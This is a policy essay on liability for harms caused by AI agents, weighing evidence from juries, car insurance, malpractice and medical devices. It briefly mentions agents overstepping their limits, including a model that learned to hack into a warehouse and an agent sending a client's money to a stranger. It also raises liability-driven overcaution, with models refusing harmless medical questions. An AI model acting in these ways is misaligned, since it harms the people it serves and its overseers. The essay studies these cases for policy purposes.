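Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, is designed to shift liability from developers towards licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI products to serve clients. Developers would be immune from civil claims over a product's errors in that work, provided they published technical documentation about the model and did not act recklessly or fraudulently. The professionals would still have to meet the usual standards of their profession.

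This makes some sense for a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis, knows its error rate and can order another test, but much less for an agent that acts before the professional can check its work. Suppose an accountant's agent sends $2 million of a client's money to a stranger, and the developer is 60% to blame and the accountant 40%. If the developer is immune, it pays nothing. The client then recovers only $800,000 if the accountant owes just their own share. If the accountant owes the full loss, they pay $2 million for an accident that was mostly the developer's fault.

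### What jurors do with the AI's share

These calculations assume that a jury will divide the blame sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by recruiting 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned some of the rules for dividing losses and gave their percentages again, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

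In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they increased the victim's share, the user's share or both in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) where they had blamed it, instead of giving all of its share to the deployer.

That number overstates the problem because it includes people who scaled up everyone's share proportionally. After allowing for that, the victim or user still got extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant who had put 10% on the victim and 15% on the AI raised the victim's share to 25%. On a $2 million loss, that change would cost the victim $300,000 under ordinary comparative fault. Some participants may just have changed their minds, though, and the study can't rule this out because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

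The researchers also found that jurors rarely adjusted their findings to help victims get paid. Among people who had learned a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had learned only rules without one. After statistical adjustments, learning about a threshold increased the proportion of answers on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. One participant cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

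Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The experiment supports this only weakly. The participants never deliberated, and the researchers didn't tell them who could afford to pay. A real jury would presumably know that OpenAI has more money than a gym-goer. The scenarios also didn't separate the developer from the deployer, so they can't show how jurors would divide blame between them.

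Joint liability wouldn't help in the 23 answers that moved the AI's blame only to the victim, because it doesn't restore damages that the victim loses through their own share of fault. It might be better to let jurors assign a share to the agent and then add it to the share of the company that is legally responsible for it. A Pennsylvania court did this with a human employee in *Spencer v. Johnson*. The jury had put 19% of the fault on the employee and 45% on the employer, and the combined 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. When the harm originates in training, the agent's share might be added to the developer's, by analogy with the rule for borrowed employees.

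## Does the threat of liability make companies safer?

Making the right company pay compensates the victims of one accident. It prevents the next accident only if companies expect to pay and take more care as a result, which requires five things:

- Somebody notices the harm.
- The victim can trace it to the company.
- The victim sues, and wins or gets a settlement.
- The company has enough money to pay.
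- The company can do something to make the harm less likely.

The first four determine how much a company expects to pay:

Expected payment = expected harm × chance that someone notices × chance of tracing it × chance of a successful claim × share of the damages the company can afford

In the warehouse example, the training fix costs $3,000 a year and prevents $12,000 of expected harm. Suppose the owners of the food notice half of the break-ins, trace half of those to the developer's model, and win half of the resulting cases. The fix then saves the developer only an eighth of $12,000, or $1,500, which is less than it costs. The developer has a financial reason to make the fix only if it expects to pay for at least a quarter of the harm.

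The first three conditions often aren't met when an AI agent causes harm. Neither of the two hacked organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Victims struggle to trace the cause because the developer holds most of the records. Even a victim that knows who harmed it may not sue. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to, and losing a place in a fitness class is too small a harm to justify hiring a lawyer. Developers do better on the last condition because they can retrain a model and measure the difference.

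### Drivers who were harder to sue

Car insurance offers a large natural experiment in limiting liability. By 1975, sixteen American states had adopted no-fault systems, in which injured people claim from their own insurer and usually can't sue the other driver unless the injury is serious. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied road deaths in every state from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the study compared them with states that had only made insurance compulsory. It estimated that no-fault increased road deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the whole country.

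The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only the four years around each change, which left much less data. Earlier studies disagreed. One found that no-fault increased deaths, another repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two found no significant effect. The law review site Jotwell calls the evidence mixed after nearly a dozen attempts.

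Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because they could die in one. An AI developer is in no physical danger when its agent breaks into a warehouse, so liability might affect its behaviour more than a driver's. But drivers know how to be more careful, for example by slowing down, while a developer may not know which change to its training would help.

### Doctors who can't be sued

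Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over their treatment at a military hospital. They can sue if a civilian hospital treats them, and their families can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, together with the closure of some military hospitals, to estimate how immunity from lawsuits affects doctors. They found that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which adds that the findings on patients' health weren't conclusive.

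Liability evidently changed what the doctors did, but much of the extra care may have been wasted. An AI developer could react similarly by making its model refuse harmless medical questions or ask for approval before every trivial step. That might help the developer in court without making anyone safer.

Research on ordinary malpractice law is divided. With funding from a hospital association, Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026). They concluded that capping damages for pain and suffering generally reduces the amount of care without making patients worse off. But Zabinski and Black found more preventable harm in hospitals after five states introduced such caps, in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022).

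Both findings could be right, since fear of a lawsuit might lead doctors to order useless tests and also lead hospitals to prevent more mistakes. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

### Makers of medical devices

Medical device companies are a closer comparison, because they design a product once and sell it to many customers.

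The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In the 1990s, makers of moderate-risk devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared the product. When the FDA moved a type of device to the lowest class, its makers no longer needed clearance but lost that defence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in the same class. Hospitalisations linked to the reclassified devices were 61% to 71% lower than the comparison predicted.

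Most of the improvement came from larger companies, which had more to lose in court. In 2015 the FDA made a similar change for devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety didn't improve. That is good evidence that lawsuits, rather than lighter regulation, made the earlier devices safer.

But Rogers studied established products such as ventilator tubing, whose faults companies understood well. The estimates suggest that moving a device to the lowest class improves safety only once the device has been on the market for about 63 years. AI agents are only a few years old and still fail in unexpected ways, so the study doesn't support replacing safety rules for agents with lawsuits.

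#### Lost inventions

Liability can also keep useful products off the market. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Many patients with the implants then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied a material for them. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that after lawsuits over jaw and breast implants, patenting of other medical implants fell by 36% compared with devices that aren't implanted. Nobody had shown these other implants to be dangerous. They estimated the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the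 implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

The researchers warn that the same could happen with AI. A developer sells a general-purpose model to many small companies, some of which would go bankrupt if they had to pay for a serious accident. If victims sued the developer instead, it might stop selling to start-ups in medicine and keep its safer customers.

But DuPont only supplied a raw material and left the testing of implants to the companies that made them. An AI developer largely determines how an agent behaves by training it. The 1998 exemption is therefore a better precedent for protecting cloud providers than for protecting a developer whose model learned to hack.

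The effect on innovation seems narrower when victims sue the company that made the product. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass lawsuits over one type of device became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices of that type. The drop lasted as long as the lawsuits, about seven years on average. The companies didn't cut back on other types of device, and their patenting didn't slow.

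Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reported deaths and injuries. The study had no data on how many patients used each device, so some of that decline could reflect lower use. But the companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which suggests they were trying to fix the problem.

### What about AI companies?

The effect on AI companies is harder to measure. The leading American developers face much the same law, so researchers have no obvious comparison group, and the law is too unsettled for anyone to know how big the threat is. OpenAI already risked a negligence claim when it restarted its hacking tests without its monitoring system in July 2026. That risk didn't stop it, but a clearer or larger one might have.

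AI companies also respond to bad publicity. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a charger that was partly plugged in. Amazon quickly changed the software after the news spread, according to Haykel. A good study would have to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the threat of paying damages. Researchers might do this for deployers by comparing companies in states that change their liability rules with similar companies elsewhere.

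### Companies that can't pay

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so it expects to pay only $5 million. This is called the judgment-proof problem. The table shows how it affects the developer's incentive to spend $20 million on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

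| Company's worth | Most it could pay | Expected payment | Worth spending $20 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |

Society would gain $80 million from the precaution whichever company took it. Strict liability wouldn't give the smallest company enough reason to take it, because that company still couldn't lose more than its assets.

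Much smaller accidents can cause the same problem. A deployer with $100,000 in the bank can pay only 5% of the $2 million loss from spoiled food. Permission limits would prevent $6,000 of expected harm a year but save this deployer only $300, less than the $2,000 they cost.

#### Punitive damages

Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for small accidents that reveal the risk of much larger ones. For example, an agent that shuts down a warehouse's refrigeration might have shut down a power grid instead. The court would make the developer pay for the spoiled food, plus an amount for the disaster that could have happened.

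In the $5 billion company's case, the expected payment is $95 million too low. If a warning accident had a 10% chance of happening, punitive damages of $950 million would close the gap, because 10% of $950 million is $95 million. If the chance were only 1%, the award would have to be $9.5 billion, which is more than the company could pay. Some disasters may also come without a warning accident.

A careful developer wouldn't normally owe punitive damages, because its conduct wasn't egregious. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so $2 million of spoiled food would allow about $18 million in punitive damages. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

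#### Compulsory insurance

A 2001 law made oil and gas drillers in Texas buy insurance for damage they couldn't afford to pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production that small drillers gave up.

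Insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased road deaths by about 2%. *On the Road Again* reports more road deaths in American states that raised the minimum insurance cover.

Whether liability makes an insured company safer probably depends on how well its insurer can reward care. In Texas, insurers considered each driller's safety record when they set premiums, according to the American Economic Association. An AI developer would make a $3,000 training fix if doing so lowered its premium by $12,000, but it would save money by skipping the fix if the premium stayed the same.

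An insurer can easily check whether a deployer limits its agents' permissions, but would find it much harder to judge how a developer trained its model. Haykel also points out that there is little data on AI accidents to estimate the risk from.

Some insurers are avoiding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Others sell specialised cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a company that tests a customer's AI system and covers certain claims if it later performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not cover a tendency to hack that the system had from the start.

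No insurer is likely to offer one developer $100 billion of cover, so compulsory insurance is more useful for small deployers and ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

#### A shared fund

The American nuclear industry shares the cost of large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. That makes about $16 billion available, and the law doesn't require the industry to pay more.

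A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another. Suppose ten developers are each worth $5 billion, and each must contribute up to $2 billion if one of the others causes a catastrophe. The risky model's developer expects to pay $5 million, and the nine others together expect to pay 0.1% of $18 billion, or $18 million. The group's expected loss is therefore $23 million, which is more than the $20 million precaution costs, so the group would gain by buying it. But the developers would have to share safety information with competitors and agree on who pays. And if the catastrophe happened, victims would recover only $23 billion of their $100 billion in losses.

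Haykel warns that if joining a fund is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others. No-fault schemes are also a weak deterrent, a problem the American oil spill fund partly avoids. It pays victims when the company responsible can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company.

#### Direct regulation

The strongest argument for regulating catastrophic risks directly is that a regulator can require the $20 million precaution before the company releases its model, however little money the company has.

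But the regulator has to know which precautions work, and strict approval discourages innovation. Rogers found that when the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to sell new devices rose by 140% to 315%. Serious accidents didn't clearly increase, though the study's preferred estimate suggested more hospitalisations. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous AI models would avoid much of the loss of innovation.

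### Immunity in return for audits

A developer that fears lawsuits may be reluctant to show outsiders how it tests its models. Some legislators therefore want to protect developers from certain claims if the developers accept audits or publish safety information. If auditors found problems before release, fewer people would be harmed and need compensation.

California's SB 813, as its sponsor amended it in May 2025, would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit developers. A developer that passed would get a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Haykel lists several weaknesses. The auditors would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general might not know enough to notice. The riskiest developers could decline to take part.

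AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that there aren't enough qualified independent auditors. It warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer.

The device study is useful evidence because FDA clearance gave companies a similar defence, and their products became safer after they lost that defence. Clearance was a fairly weak check, so a tougher audit might work better, but no audit will cover everything. If the auditors had never heard of the training fix, a certified developer would have no financial reason to make it, and the owners of the food would have lost their claim.

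A partial shield would do less damage. Haykel suggests limiting what an audited developer can owe, or protecting it only against claims from its customers. The second option is better for strangers, who could still sue for the full loss. But strangers may bring the largest claims, so this option would protect developers less, and fewer might volunteer for audits. Legislators could solve that by making the audits compulsory.

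### Would companies stop reporting incidents?

Companies have good reason to think that reporting an accident will get them sued. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device report many accidents in summaries that it didn't publish. They reported 5.8 million events this way. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but that unpublished reports had no such effect. They found no sign that companies were using the system to hide serious accidents, though they could see only what companies had reported to the FDA.

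AI developers are even more tempted to stay quiet, because their victims may not know that anything happened. OpenAI and Anthropic still published detailed accounts of their incidents in 2026, so the risk of being sued doesn't always prevent disclosure. But these accounts don't show how many incidents other companies kept secret.

The Trump administration's demand that companies disclose incidents immediately might make them report known incidents sooner. It could also discourage them from searching old test runs, as Anthropic had done, for incidents they don't yet know about.

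The penalty for hiding an incident needs to be large. If reporting an incident would lead to $2 million in claims, and a company that hides it has a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of hiding it is $200,000. To make reporting cheaper, the law would need to add a penalty of more than $18 million for hiding it.

Lawsuits can also delay repairs. Lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case, because claimants may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer might put off retraining a dangerous model for the same reason. Many American courts already restrict this kind of evidence, and a clear rule for AI would remove this reason to delay.

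Aviation offers a possible compromise on reporting. In the United States, claimants can't use the official accident investigators' conclusions about the probable cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, but they can generally use the facts the investigators collected. A similar rule for AI could prevent claimants from using a developer's own analysis of what went wrong, while requiring the developer to preserve the logs and tell each victim what the agent did. The developer could then investigate its mistakes without creating evidence against itself, and victims would know whom to sue.
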